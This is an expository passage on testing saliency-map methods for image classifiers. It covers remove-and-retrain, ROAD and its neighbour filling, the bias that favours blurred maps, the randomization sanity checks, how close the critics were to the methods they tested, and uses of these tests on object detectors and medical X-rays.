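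*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the computations behind saliency maps instead of the maps themselves. It describes the backward pass as a game in which players choose paths from the output to the pixels, so each saliency method gives a probability distribution over paths. The Hellinger distance between two such distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no path in common. Under cascading randomization, this distance separated trained networks from randomized ones even where the maps looked alike.

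For example, suppose that all of a pixel's relevance flows through unit A in one network and through unit B in another, and that the pixel's total relevance is the same in both. The maps are identical, but the distance between the path distributions is 1. The measure can therefore show that a method's backward pass uses the weights, but the user of a saliency map sees only the pixels, so information lost before it reaches them does not help.

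Papers that introduce new methods or models also report the original test, with varying care. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found low rank correlation after randomization and took this to suggest that its maps highlight "indeed what the model sees". Low correlation does not support that conclusion, because a map of random noise would have scored just as low. Sarpong and Commey correctly describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reported an unfavourable result for one of its own methods, SplitLRP, whose maps had a Spearman correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after randomization. It cited the critique by Binder and colleagues and used the test as one diagnostic among several.

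## Removing the highlighted pixels and retraining the model

A saliency map ranks pixels, so researchers can delete the top-ranked pixels and measure how much worse the network performs. Occlusion tests do this with the original network, which was not trained on images with missing pixels and may perform worse for that reason alone. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by training a new network on the altered images. They called the procedure remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, and presented it at NeurIPS in 2019.

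### The procedure and its controls

The test has five steps:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Use a saliency method to score every pixel of every training and test image for that network.
3. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, with the average colour of the dataset.
4. Train a new network from random weights on the damaged training images.
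5. Measure the new network's accuracy on the damaged test images.

Low accuracy after retraining is evidence for the saliency method, because it means the method found pixels that even a retrained network needs. Hooker and colleagues removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks at each level to average out random variation between runs.

Retraining takes by far the most computation of any step. "A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" justifies it with an experiment that needs no saliency method, in which a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph were replaced. A ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of the clean images correctly got only 0.5% of the damaged ones right, while a new ResNet-50 trained on the damaged images got 63.53% right. Only about 13 of the 76 points that the first network lost came from lost information.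 The rest came from testing it on images unlike those it was trained on. Without retraining, a saliency method would get credit for all 76 points.

Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 throughout, on three photograph datasets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (500 bird species) and Food 101 (101 dishes). They compared 18 estimators, or ways of ranking pixels, including Gradient, GBP and IG with a black reference input, each also in squared, SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions. For every estimator and dataset they made ten modified datasets, five with the top pixels removed and five with only the top pixels kept. They trained five networks on each of the 540 modified datasets, for a total of 2,700.

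Two of the rankings were controls, one random and the other from a Sobel filter, which is a simple edge detector. Neither uses the network's weights, so if a saliency method does no better than these controls, the test gives no evidence that the method found anything in the network.

### Toy data with a known answer

To check the test itself, Hooker and colleagues generated examples with 16 features, of which four were informative:

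$$x_i = 0.1\,a_i z + d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th feature, and the label depends only on whether the random number $z$ is positive. The numbers $a_i$ and $d_i$ are fixed across the dataset, and only the first four $a_i$ are nonzero, so only the first four features contain $z$. All 16 features contain a little noise $\epsilon_i$ and the disturbance $\eta$, which is typically much larger than the term with $z$.

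They fitted a linear model and removed features according to the true ranking, a random ranking and the reverse of the true ranking, which starts with the twelve uninformative features. The reversed ranking should get the worst score. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly under this ranking, as if the ranking had put the important features first. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all twelve uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

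Three features are enough to explain the difference. The numbers are invented, and the small noise is left out:

$$x_1 = 0.2z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = 0.1z + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

A model that computes $x_1 - x_3 = 0.2z$ labels every example correctly. Replacing $x_3$ with its average, 0, makes the same model compute $0.2z + \eta$. The disturbance $\eta$ is usually larger in magnitude than $0.2z$, so accuracy drops to about 56%. A retrained model can compute $x_1 - x_2 = 0.1z$ instead and still label every example correctly.

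The example supports retraining but also shows a problem with it. The feature $x_3$ contains no information about the label, but the original model needs it to cancel $\eta$, so a faithful map of that model would highlight $x_3$. Remove-and-retrain would give such a map a lower score, because it measures how much the features reveal about the label, which can differ from how much the model relies on them.

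### Results on photographs

The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks retrained after removing 90% of the pixels. Lower accuracy indicates a better method.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Sobel filter | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| IG | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
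| GBP | 59.76 | 75.69 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of Gradient | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of IG | 14.93 | 27.81 | 29.41 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of GBP | 5.21 | 24.95 | 15.53 |
| VarGrad of Gradient | 9.23 | 15.69 | 10.41 |

Gradient, IG and GBP all did worse than the random ranking at this level. Hooker and colleagues wrote that this held at every level, but in their figures GBP was slightly ahead of the random ranking on all three datasets when 10% of the pixels were removed. On Birdsnap, for example, the retrained model's accuracy, where lower is better, was 58.47% with GBP and 60.11% with the random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help, and when applied to Gradient and IG it was worse than a single map, although it needs 15 times as many maps.

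Some of the poor results come from how the pixels were ranked. The three plain methods give positive and negative values, and the ranking ran from the most positive to the most negative. A pixel with a large negative derivative affects the class score as strongly as one with an equally large positive derivative, yet it was ranked last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values before ranking, which orders pixels by magnitude, the plain methods did slightly better than the random ranking, and GBP gained about 8 points at 90% removal. The finding that these methods are worse than random therefore applies only to signed rankings.

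Squaring also separates SmoothGrad from its successful variant, SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging. Suppose that four noisy copies of an image give these gradients at two pixels:

| | Gradients | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Pixel B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

SmoothGrad ranks B first because the gradients at A cancel, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad rank A first. The average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average, so these two methods give nearly the same result when the average is small. Hooker and colleagues suspected this was the case for many images. SmoothGrad-Squared had never appeared in a paper, but it was the default setting in SmoothGrad's public code.

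They could not explain why the two variants did so well, since squaring alone brought only small gains. They did notice that the variants seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread thinly over the picture.

### A different network and redundant pixels

One objection is that the saliency map describes the original network, while accuracy is measured on the retrained one. Hooker and colleagues replied that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy does not fall, either the pixels were not useful to the original network or other pixels contain the same information.

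A drop in accuracy needs to be compared with a control, because removing random pixels also lowers accuracy. The test also has a serious limit. Suppose that two pixels always have the same value and a network reads only the left one. A faithful map highlights the left pixel, but after that pixel is removed, a new network learns to read the right one and loses no accuracy. The faithful map therefore gets the same score as a map that highlights the pixel the original network ignored. Accuracy changes only if both pixels are removed.

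Photographs contain many such duplicates, as the 63.53% accuracy with a random tenth of the pixels shows. Larger features can also stand in for each other. If the snow were removed from the pictures used by the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, a new network trained on them could learn to recognise the animals instead. Its good accuracy would then count against a map that had correctly highlighted the snow.

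Hooker and colleagues recommended measuring accuracy after removing several different fractions of the pixels, because a sudden drop would show where the last copy of a redundant feature was removed. They also warned that the test fails for models that don't use all their inputs, such as a simple decision rule on redundant features. For these models, a random ranking of features can score better than the best possible ranking unless the researcher computes new saliency maps after each retraining. They considered this step unnecessary for deep networks, and it would have required too much computation at their scale.

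### Class information in the shape of the hole

A retrained network can also learn from which pixels were removed. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) turned each method's selection of pixels into a black-and-white mask and trained a ResNet-18 to predict the class from the mask alone. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from IG with SmoothGrad, compared with 85% with the full photographs.

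They analysed the leak with mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing tells us about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the damaged image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy of the retrained network. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask adds when the damaged image is already known.

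Suppose a task has two equally common classes, "object on the left" and "object on the right", and a perfect map marks exactly the object. After the removal, the remaining pixels contain no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The mask shows which side the object was on, so the second term is 1 bit. If grey fills the hole, the image already shows where the hole is, so the mask adds no information and the third term is 0. The total is then 1 bit, the retrained network is always right, and the perfect map gets the worst possible score. If the filling hides the hole completely, the third term is 1 bit, the total is 0 and the network can only guess.

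Rong and colleagues trained a small network to find the replaced pixels, and it made almost no mistakes when they were all filled with a single colour such as grey. They therefore replaced each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones by 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the averages form a system of equations that a computer can solve quickly. They then added a little random noise so that the network could not detect the averages.

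This filling made the test more consistent. A researcher can remove the most important pixels first and look for a large drop in accuracy, or remove the least important first and look for a small one. A sound test should rank the methods similarly in both orders. Rong and colleagues compared eight versions of IG and GBP on CIFAR-10 and measured the rank correlation between the resulting league tables:

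| Rankings compared | Single-colour filling | Neighbour filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD, short for remove and debias, omitted retraining because it now made little difference. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

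The gain in consistency may not hold more widely. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, compared eight saliency methods on six kinds of network, four datasets and both removal orders. The rankings changed considerably from one setting to another, and ROAD was no more consistent than simple baselines. However, the rankings stayed stable across snapshots from different points in one network's training, so measurement noise is not the main cause of the changes.

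The leak and the signed ranking together probably explain an odd pattern in Hooker and colleagues' supplementary figures. On Birdsnap, networks trained on only the top tenth of the pixels, as ranked by IG with SmoothGrad, reached 65.36% accuracy, and networks trained on only the bottom tenth reached 64.54%. Both are close to the 66.65% for complete photographs, while a random tenth gave about 38%. The bottom of a signed ranking contains the strongly negative pixels, which may well lie on the bird. The positions of the remaining pixels, whether from the top or the bottom, can also give the new network information about the class. So a plain method can do "worse than random" in remove-and-retrain because its mask is more informative than a random one.

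### Blurring a map improves its score

Researchers noticed early on that smooth maps do well in this test. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, found Grad-CAM far ahead of Gradient, IG and GBP on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap. They attributed this to its smooth maps, which cover a feature completely, while grainy maps leave parts of it visible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, found Grad-CAM slightly ahead of their own finely detailed method. The gap closed when they smoothed their maps.

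Neither group treated this as a fault in the test, but Song, Cha and Seo (2026) did in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They relied on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. Blurring a saliency map uses only the map, so for any given image, the blurred map cannot contain more information about the network than the original did. If blurring improves the score, the improvement must come from something other than information about the network.

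They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on CUB-200, a collection of 200 bird species. They smoothed each map in two ways. A Gaussian filter replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it, and max-pooling replaces it with the largest value in a 3 × 3 window. They compared nine kinds of map at three removal levels on the three datasets, which gives 81 comparisons, each averaged over five training runs. The table counts the comparisons in which smoothing lowered the accuracy and so improved the score:

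| Test | Max-pooling | Gaussian filter |
|---|---|---|
| Remove-and-retrain | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

Some of the differences were small, and a count does not show their size. The comparisons are not independent, because they share datasets and methods. The direction is still clear except for Grad-CAM, whose results were mixed, probably because its maps are already smooth.

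Song and colleagues also measured each mask's total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of eight pixels, the masks 11110000 and 10101010 both remove half the pixels, but their total variations are 1 and 7. Across the unsmoothed maps, a linear function of total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the removal level.

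#### The two-pixel counterexample

They also proved that a map can lose all its information about the network and still get a better score. An image in their example has two pixels, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each black or white with equal probability, and its label is the value of $X_1$. A hidden variable $Z$, equal to 1 or 2 with equal probability, stands for the network and the saliency method, and determines which pixel the map marks as important. The map is (2, 1) if $Z = 1$ and (1, 2) if $Z = 2$, so anyone who sees it knows $Z$. The test removes the higher-ranked pixel:

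| | $Z = 1$ | $Z = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original map | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| What remains of the image | $X_2$ | $X_1$ |
| Best possible accuracy after retraining | 50% | 100% |
| Processed map | (3, 2.9) | (3, 2.9) |
| What remains of the image | $X_2$ | $X_2$ |
| Best possible accuracy after retraining | 50% | 50% |

The processing writes the sum of the two values in the first position and a slightly smaller number in the second. The sum is always 3, so the processed map is the same for every $Z$. The map contains no information about the network or the method, yet the average accuracy falls from 75% to 50%, which counts as an improvement.

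The example is valid but contrived. The processing helps because it always puts the first pixel on top, and the first pixel happens to determine the label. Somebody who knew nothing about the data would have been as likely to put the second pixel on top, which would have raised the accuracy to 100%. The proof shows that a map can score better without being more informative, but not how often this happens in practice, so the blurring experiments matter more.

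Those experiments are open to an objection too. Blurring a saliency map adds no information about the network, but it might still make the map more accurate if the pixels that the network uses tend to lie next to each other. The blurred map would then deserve its better score.

Another experiment by Song and colleagues answers much of this objection, because it uses masks that never had anything to do with a network. On CUB-200 they removed either randomly scattered pixels or a single rectangle in a random place, and retrained the network each time. The table gives its accuracy in per cent:

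| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| One random block | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

With 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy fell to 5.3% for the random block and 62.0% for the scattered pixels. A network can guess a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing object such as a bird. The test therefore scores the random block as an excellent saliency method. Blurring may make some maps more accurate, but it would improve their scores on this test even if it didn't.

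ROAD has the same problem, as the second row of the blurring results shows. Its neighbour filling addresses a separate flaw, the leak through the mask, and may even favour blocks. Directly neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so an average of the neighbours restores an isolated pixel quite well, but in the middle of a large block it produces only a smooth patch. Averaging the results of many settings, as Duan and colleagues do in their combined ranking, would not remove the bias either if every setting shares it.

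Song and colleagues do not want researchers to abandon remove-and-retrain. They recommend that researchers report the masks' total variation alongside the scores and avoid ranking methods by the scores alone.

### What remains of the case for SmoothGrad-Squared

The blur bias makes it doubtful that the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad was "important progress", as Hooker and colleagues called it. Both methods average many maps without letting positive and negative values cancel, and both remove whole objects. Their masks resemble blocks more than scattered pixels. The random ranking in the 2018 experiments removed scattered pixels, so it was a much weaker control than a random block would have been.

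A rough comparison suggests how much mask shape could explain, though it uses two bird datasets and differently trained networks, so only large differences are meaningful. With 90% of the pixels removed, SmoothGrad-Squared of GBP lowered Birdsnap accuracy to 5.21%, and a random block lowered CUB-200 accuracy to the same level. At this level of removal, a mask that ignores the network can match the celebrated result.

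At 10% removal, by contrast, removing the pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared of GBP left Birdsnap accuracy 21 points lower than removing scattered random pixels did. Removing a random block on CUB-200 left accuracy only 10 points lower. A small random block often misses the bird, whereas SmoothGrad-Squared probably finds it. That doesn't show what the network used, since covering the bird would hurt any bird classifier.

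Rong and colleagues' results add to the doubt. When they filled the removed pixels in from their neighbours, the four versions of IG on CIFAR-10 ranked, from best to worst, ordinary SmoothGrad, plain IG, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Ordinary SmoothGrad had been the worst of the four when the most important pixels were removed first and filled with a single colour. For GBP, however, SmoothGrad-Squared remained among the best. The order of these methods therefore depends on the filling and on the underlying map, and nobody has shown that SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad describes a network more faithfully than the plain methods do. Comparing both with random blocks, or with maps of equal total variation made without the network, would test this directly.

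### Four tests and their verdicts

The table compares the results of remove-and-retrain with those of three other tests. The input invariance column, based on Kindermans and colleagues, shows whether a map stays the same under an input shift that the network cancels. The column on randomized weights follows Adebayo and colleagues, as corrected in 2020. The occlusion results come from Binder and colleagues, except the one for Grad-CAM, which comes from Zhang and colleagues. The last column uses the results of Hooker and colleagues, with those of Khakzar and colleagues for Gradient x Input and Grad-CAM. A dash means no clear verdict.

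| Method | Input invariance | Model randomization | Occlusion | Remove-and-retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | Pass | Behind GBP and LRP | Worse than random; slightly better if squared |
| Gradient x Input | Fail | Signs change, picture hardly does | Behind GBP and LRP | Weak |
| IG | Depends on the reference input | Signs change, picture hardly does | Behind GBP and LRP | Worse than random; slightly better if squared |
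| GBP | Pass | Fail for the upper layers | Good | Mostly worse than random; slightly better if squared |
| Grad-CAM | Pass, by its formula | Pass by eye, high SSIM | Good | Good |
| LRP | Fail for the basic rule | Poor for several rules | Good for several rules | – |
| SmoothGrad | Same as the underlying method | – | – | No better than random |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | Same as the underlying method | – | – | Far better than random |

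Kindermans and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but it would pass their input-shift test. Grad-CAM uses only the activations in the last convolutional layer and their gradients, and a cancelled shift changes neither.

The tests give conflicting results because they favour different properties, some of which have little to do with faithfulness. Input invariance favours methods that never multiply by the pixel values. Model randomization checks whether a map depends on the weights, but a noisy map also scores well. Occlusion measures how much the trained network's output changes when a region is removed, which favours maps that locate the object, even if they would be the same for another class. Remove-and-retrain measures how much information about the label remains in the dataset after the highlighted pixels are removed, so it favours maps that highlight large connected regions.

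Gradient does well on the first two tests because it uses the weights without the pixel values and because its maps are noisy. It does worse on the other two because the same noise scatters its top pixels over the image.

GBP has the most contradictory results. Its maps barely depend on the upper layers, so it fails when researchers randomize those layers, but the bright edges in its maps are concentrated on the object. The occlusion test of Binder and colleagues ranks whole patches, 8 or 15 pixels wide, by their average value, and GBP's top patches tend to cover the object. Remove-and-retrain deletes single pixels, so it removes the edges GBP highlights and leaves a grey outline of the object. Khakzar and colleagues observed that the pictures remained recognisable after this deletion, and a new network can learn from the outline. The two deletion tests disagree about GBP partly because one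 deletes patches and the other deletes pixels.

Grad-CAM does best in the table, but its four good results are not independent confirmations. The first follows from its formula and would hold for any method that uses only the later layers. The second rests on visual judgment, since SSIM remained high. In the two deletion tests, Grad-CAM benefits from its coarse grid, which produces smooth, connected regions. None of these studies compared its maps with equally smooth maps made without the network, so nobody knows how much of its lead comes from smoothness alone.

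## Who made the corrections and how the field took them up

Been Kim, a researcher at Google Brain, helped invent SmoothGrad in 2017. She also co-wrote the papers on input shifts, randomization and remove-and-retrain, all of which tested SmoothGrad. In the 2018 randomization paper, Adebayo and colleagues thanked Martin Wattenberg, another of SmoothGrad's inventors, for his feedback, and Google's PAIR team for the open-source code that computed the maps. Much of the criticism therefore came from colleagues of the people who invented the methods. Whether it counts as outside correction depends on whether "outside" means outside the group that invented a method, its institution, or the research field.

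### How close the critics were to the methods

| Critical work | Had a critic invented one of the tested methods? | Did a critic work where one was invented? |
|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016 | Yes, Vedaldi co-wrote the 2013 paper on Gradient | Yes, Oxford |
| Kindermans and colleagues, 2017 | Yes, SmoothGrad and PatternAttribution | Yes, Google |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Yes, SmoothGrad | Yes, Google |
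| Nie and colleagues, 2018 | No | No |
| Hooker and colleagues, 2018 | Yes, SmoothGrad | Yes, Google |
| Sixt and colleagues, 2020 | No | No |

Only Nie and colleagues, at Rice University, and Sixt and colleagues, at the Free University of Berlin, were outsiders by both standards. LRP, one of the main methods Sixt and colleagues criticized, also came from Berlin, but mostly from the Technical University and a Fraunhofer institute. All the critics worked in the field, doing research on machine learning or computer vision and presenting their criticism at its conferences and workshops. Adebayo was the closest to a newcomer, since he did the 2018 work during a Google residency programme and listed an MIT address.

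Critics who also invent methods might favour their own, and PatternAttribution gives some reason for concern. Several of its inventors designed the input-shift tests, and it was the only attribution method to pass them all. Sixt and colleagues, who had no stake in it, later found its weakness. The tests were not unfair, but inventors have little reason to look for a test that their own method fails. However, Kim and her co-authors reported that ordinary SmoothGrad, which Kim had helped invent, did no better than a random ranking in remove-and-retrain.

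The Google critics' workshop paper classed IG, a method from another Google team, as insensitive. The two methods that failed outright in the conference paper, GBP and Guided Grad-CAM, came from universities, but so did Grad-CAM, which passed.

The defences came from inventors too. Two of IG's inventors answered the workshop paper, and several of LRP's inventors criticised the randomization test four years later. Their stake in the methods is a reason to be careful about the standards they chose, but they also had the motive and knowledge to find real errors. IG's inventors, for example, knew their formula well enough to spot the effect of the shared black pixels. Kokhlikyan and colleagues, who compared IG with and without its multiplier, had a different interest because they develop Captum, a free library of saliency methods whose users need to know which methods to trust.

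### Public tools and low cost

Anyone with a graphics card could have run the main test. Adebayo and colleagues used a trained copy of Inception v3 that Google distributes with TensorFlow, and the code for the saliency methods was also open. The test requires no training. It computes 18 maps for each image and method, one from the trained network and one after each of the 17 randomization steps. Remove-and-retrain required training 2,700 networks, which few university groups could have afforded in 2018. The label randomization test also requires training a new network, which is probably why the researchers ran it only on small networks and small images.

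Limited resources don't explain the timing, though. GBP dates from 2014, and a reader with the right idea could have randomized a public network's weights to test it that year. Mahendran and Vedaldi came close in 2016, but Selvaraju and colleagues built Guided Grad-CAM on GBP the same year.

The replication code was still missing in July 2019, well after the conference paper came out. *Compare Gradient Attribution Maps* (2020), an example project from MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, links to the finished repository. The project dates from June 2020, so the code had probably appeared by then, but MathWorks edited the project until 2024 and may have added the link later.

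The delay mattered less than it might have because the test is simple enough to rebuild, as MathWorks did in MATLAB. The delay may have mattered more for the bug in the GBP experiments.

### How the test became routine

IG's inventors replied within months, and the conference version of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* took up part of their criticism. Passing the sanity checks soon became a selling point. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021), for example, presented a method related to Grad-CAM that produces sharper maps, and its subtitle included "sanity preserving".

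Other inventors of new methods ran the test as well. Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, scored parts of an image by whether the prediction needs them and whether they are enough to produce it. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, scored wavelets, which are small patterns of a given size and position, instead of pixels. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* introduced a classifier that produces its own maps. The four papers ran the check in quite different ways:

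| Paper | Network | Evidence | Where randomization began | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalwana and colleagues | ResNet | Example pictures | Output | By eye |
| Xuan and colleagues | VGG-16 | One image | Output | By eye |
| *Disentangling Visual Transformers* | The paper's own classifier | Curves and a few pictures | Output | Absolute rank correlation and Pearson correlation |
| Kasmi and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Average over 1,000 images | Input | Rank correlation |

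All four reported a pass on the randomization check. Xuan and colleagues compared their method with seven others on three networks, using every correctly classified picture from two validation sets of 50,000 and 5,794 images. But for the randomization check, they showed maps for one picture and reported a pass because the maps changed. They did not run the check on the other seven methods.

If a method's maps stay the same for 10% of images, a single randomly chosen image has a 90% chance of not showing the problem, and a set of 15 has a 21% chance. A set of 1,000 would almost certainly show it. An image that the researchers picked themselves is even weaker evidence than a random one.

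Kasmi and colleagues had enough images, but they randomized the layers from the first one up, although they describe the usual procedure as running from the top down. Hedström and colleagues had found that every method's maps change more in the bottom-up order. This order also cannot show that a method ignores the top layers, because the lower layers are already random by the time the top ones change, so GBP would probably pass this version of the test.

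Sundararajan and Taly had measured in 2018 how similar two maps are when they share nothing but the image, but none of the four did this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* interprets correlations that level off below 0.5 as a large change, but shared zeros alone can bring the absolute rank correlation of two unrelated maps to that level. Kasmi and colleagues suggested that the maps of their IG version changed less than those of their SmoothGrad version because even random networks respond more to coarse patterns than to fine ones. Comparing the maps of two random networks would have shown how much of the similarity this explains.

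Jalwana and colleagues also conjectured on theoretical grounds that their maps will always pass the sanity checks, because the maps come entirely from signals inside the model apart from a simple enlargement. That reason is not sufficient, since a map of the first layer's activations also comes entirely from the model, yet randomizing every later layer would leave it unchanged.

### Extending the test to object detectors

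Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, took the test to networks that both name objects and draw boxes around them. They tested GBP, IG and the SmoothGrad versions of both on three detectors. For 15 randomly chosen images, they judged by eye whether the maps of the randomized network looked like an edge detector's, still highlighted only the object of interest, changed texture, and so on. Six such criteria gave a score of up to 7, where a higher score means more sensitivity to the weights:

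| Detector | GBP | GBP with SmoothGrad | IG | IG with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

They concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. The table supports this for GBP, whose score ranges from 1 to 7, but much less for IG, which scores 5 or 7 everywhere. As they point out, GBP gets a perfect score on EfficientDet because that detector contains no ReLUs, so GBP has nothing to modify and works like Gradient. That score is therefore not evidence about GBP as people normally use it.

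The low scores on Faster R-CNN come from a chequerboard pattern that appears in the maps after randomization. The pattern also raises SSIM, even though its centre moves across the image. The verdicts are inconsistent, since a figure caption says that Faster R-CNN fails the test, while the text says that all the saliency methods pass it for detectors, because the maps changed in some respect. It is hard to see how any method could fail such a loose criterion.

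### Chest X-rays

Medical studies used saliency maps widely before anyone had tested them on medical images. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) cites examples from 2017 to 2019 in which researchers used the maps to justify a network's predictions and to locate abnormalities, and it tests the maps on pneumonia X-rays. Later that year, Arun, Gaw and colleagues published a larger study, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. Most of them worked at a radiology research centre in Boston, so in this case the test did reach people outside machine learning, though they had help from Adebayo, a machine learning researcher who co-authored the paper and helped write the randomization code.

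They used two public collections of chest X-rays in which radiology experts had marked the abnormal regions. One had 10,675 images, some showing a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with air around it), and the other had 14,863 images for detecting pneumonia. They fine-tuned two standard classifiers, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, on each collection and made saliency maps with eight methods.

To measure how well a map located the abnormality, they treated each pixel's value as a score for whether the pixel was abnormal and computed the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that are abnormal, recall is the share of abnormal pixels that the map highlights, and a perfect map has an area of 1. They compared the maps with the output of a network trained to find the abnormality and with an average of all the expert markings in the training and validation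 images. The average is the same blob for every patient and contains no information about the classifier.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the expert markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| IG with SmoothGrad, the worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI, a 2019 method that builds on IG and highlights whole regions, was the only one that beat the fixed blob. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, GBP and Guided Grad-CAM did about as well as the blob, and the other four did worse. On the pneumonia images, SmoothGrad maps of an untrained network located the disease better than those of the trained one, and GBP and IG did about equally well with either network. A doctor who saw one of these maps highlight the pneumonia would have no reason to attribute that to the network's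 training.

The randomization test had a sensible control. A method passed if the similarity (SSIM) between its maps for the trained and fully randomized networks was lower than the average similarity between its maps for two different patients. The researchers calculated that average from 50 random pairs.

| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia | Verdict of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Fail | Pass | Pass |
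| IG | Fail | Fail | Split |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| GBP | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| XRAI | Fail | Fail | Not tested |
| SmoothGrad, IG with SmoothGrad | Fail | Pass | – |

GBP and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both collections, the reverse of the 2018 result. This is most likely because Arun and colleagues judged the methods at the last step, when the lower layers were random too. The 2020 erratum acknowledged that GBP's maps change at that point. Arun and colleagues' result does not contradict the finding that GBP ignores the upper layers.

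The threshold also differs between methods. Suppose that one method's maps for two different patients have an average SSIM of 0.2, and its maps before and after randomization have an average of 0.25. Another method's figures are 0.8 and 0.7. The first method fails and the second passes, although randomization changed the first method's maps far more. The control tests whether randomizing the network changes a method's maps as much as changing the patient does, but it cannot rank the methods.

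Arun and colleagues also tested whether two networks trained separately on the same images produce similar maps. For pneumothorax, the average SSIM between the two networks' maps was 0.643 for XRAI and 0.176 for SmoothGrad. For two networks trained to outline the abnormality, the figure was 0.976. Low agreement is a problem for a doctor, but it is weak evidence against a saliency method, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis in different ways, and faithful maps would then differ.

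The localization scores have a similar weakness. A chest tube in an X-ray suggests that the patient has a pneumothorax, so a network can learn to look for one. A faithful map would then highlight the tube and get a low score, because much of the tube lies outside the marked region. Arun and colleagues gave this example themselves, and it doesn't undermine their advice that anyone who wants to locate an abnormality should train a network to do that.

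### Checks in applied studies

Applied researchers outside computer science have since run the randomization test, some more carefully than the inventors of new methods. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* compared two methods of drawing maps. With LeGrad, randomizing a network's last block changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images, but the maps still correlated with the originals at more than 0.93. The study therefore showed only maps from the other method, whose correlation fell close to zero. For two of the networks, it fell below the correlation between maps of different images. Even so, the study calls passing the test "a weak guarantee", partly because no veterinary specialist had assessed the maps.

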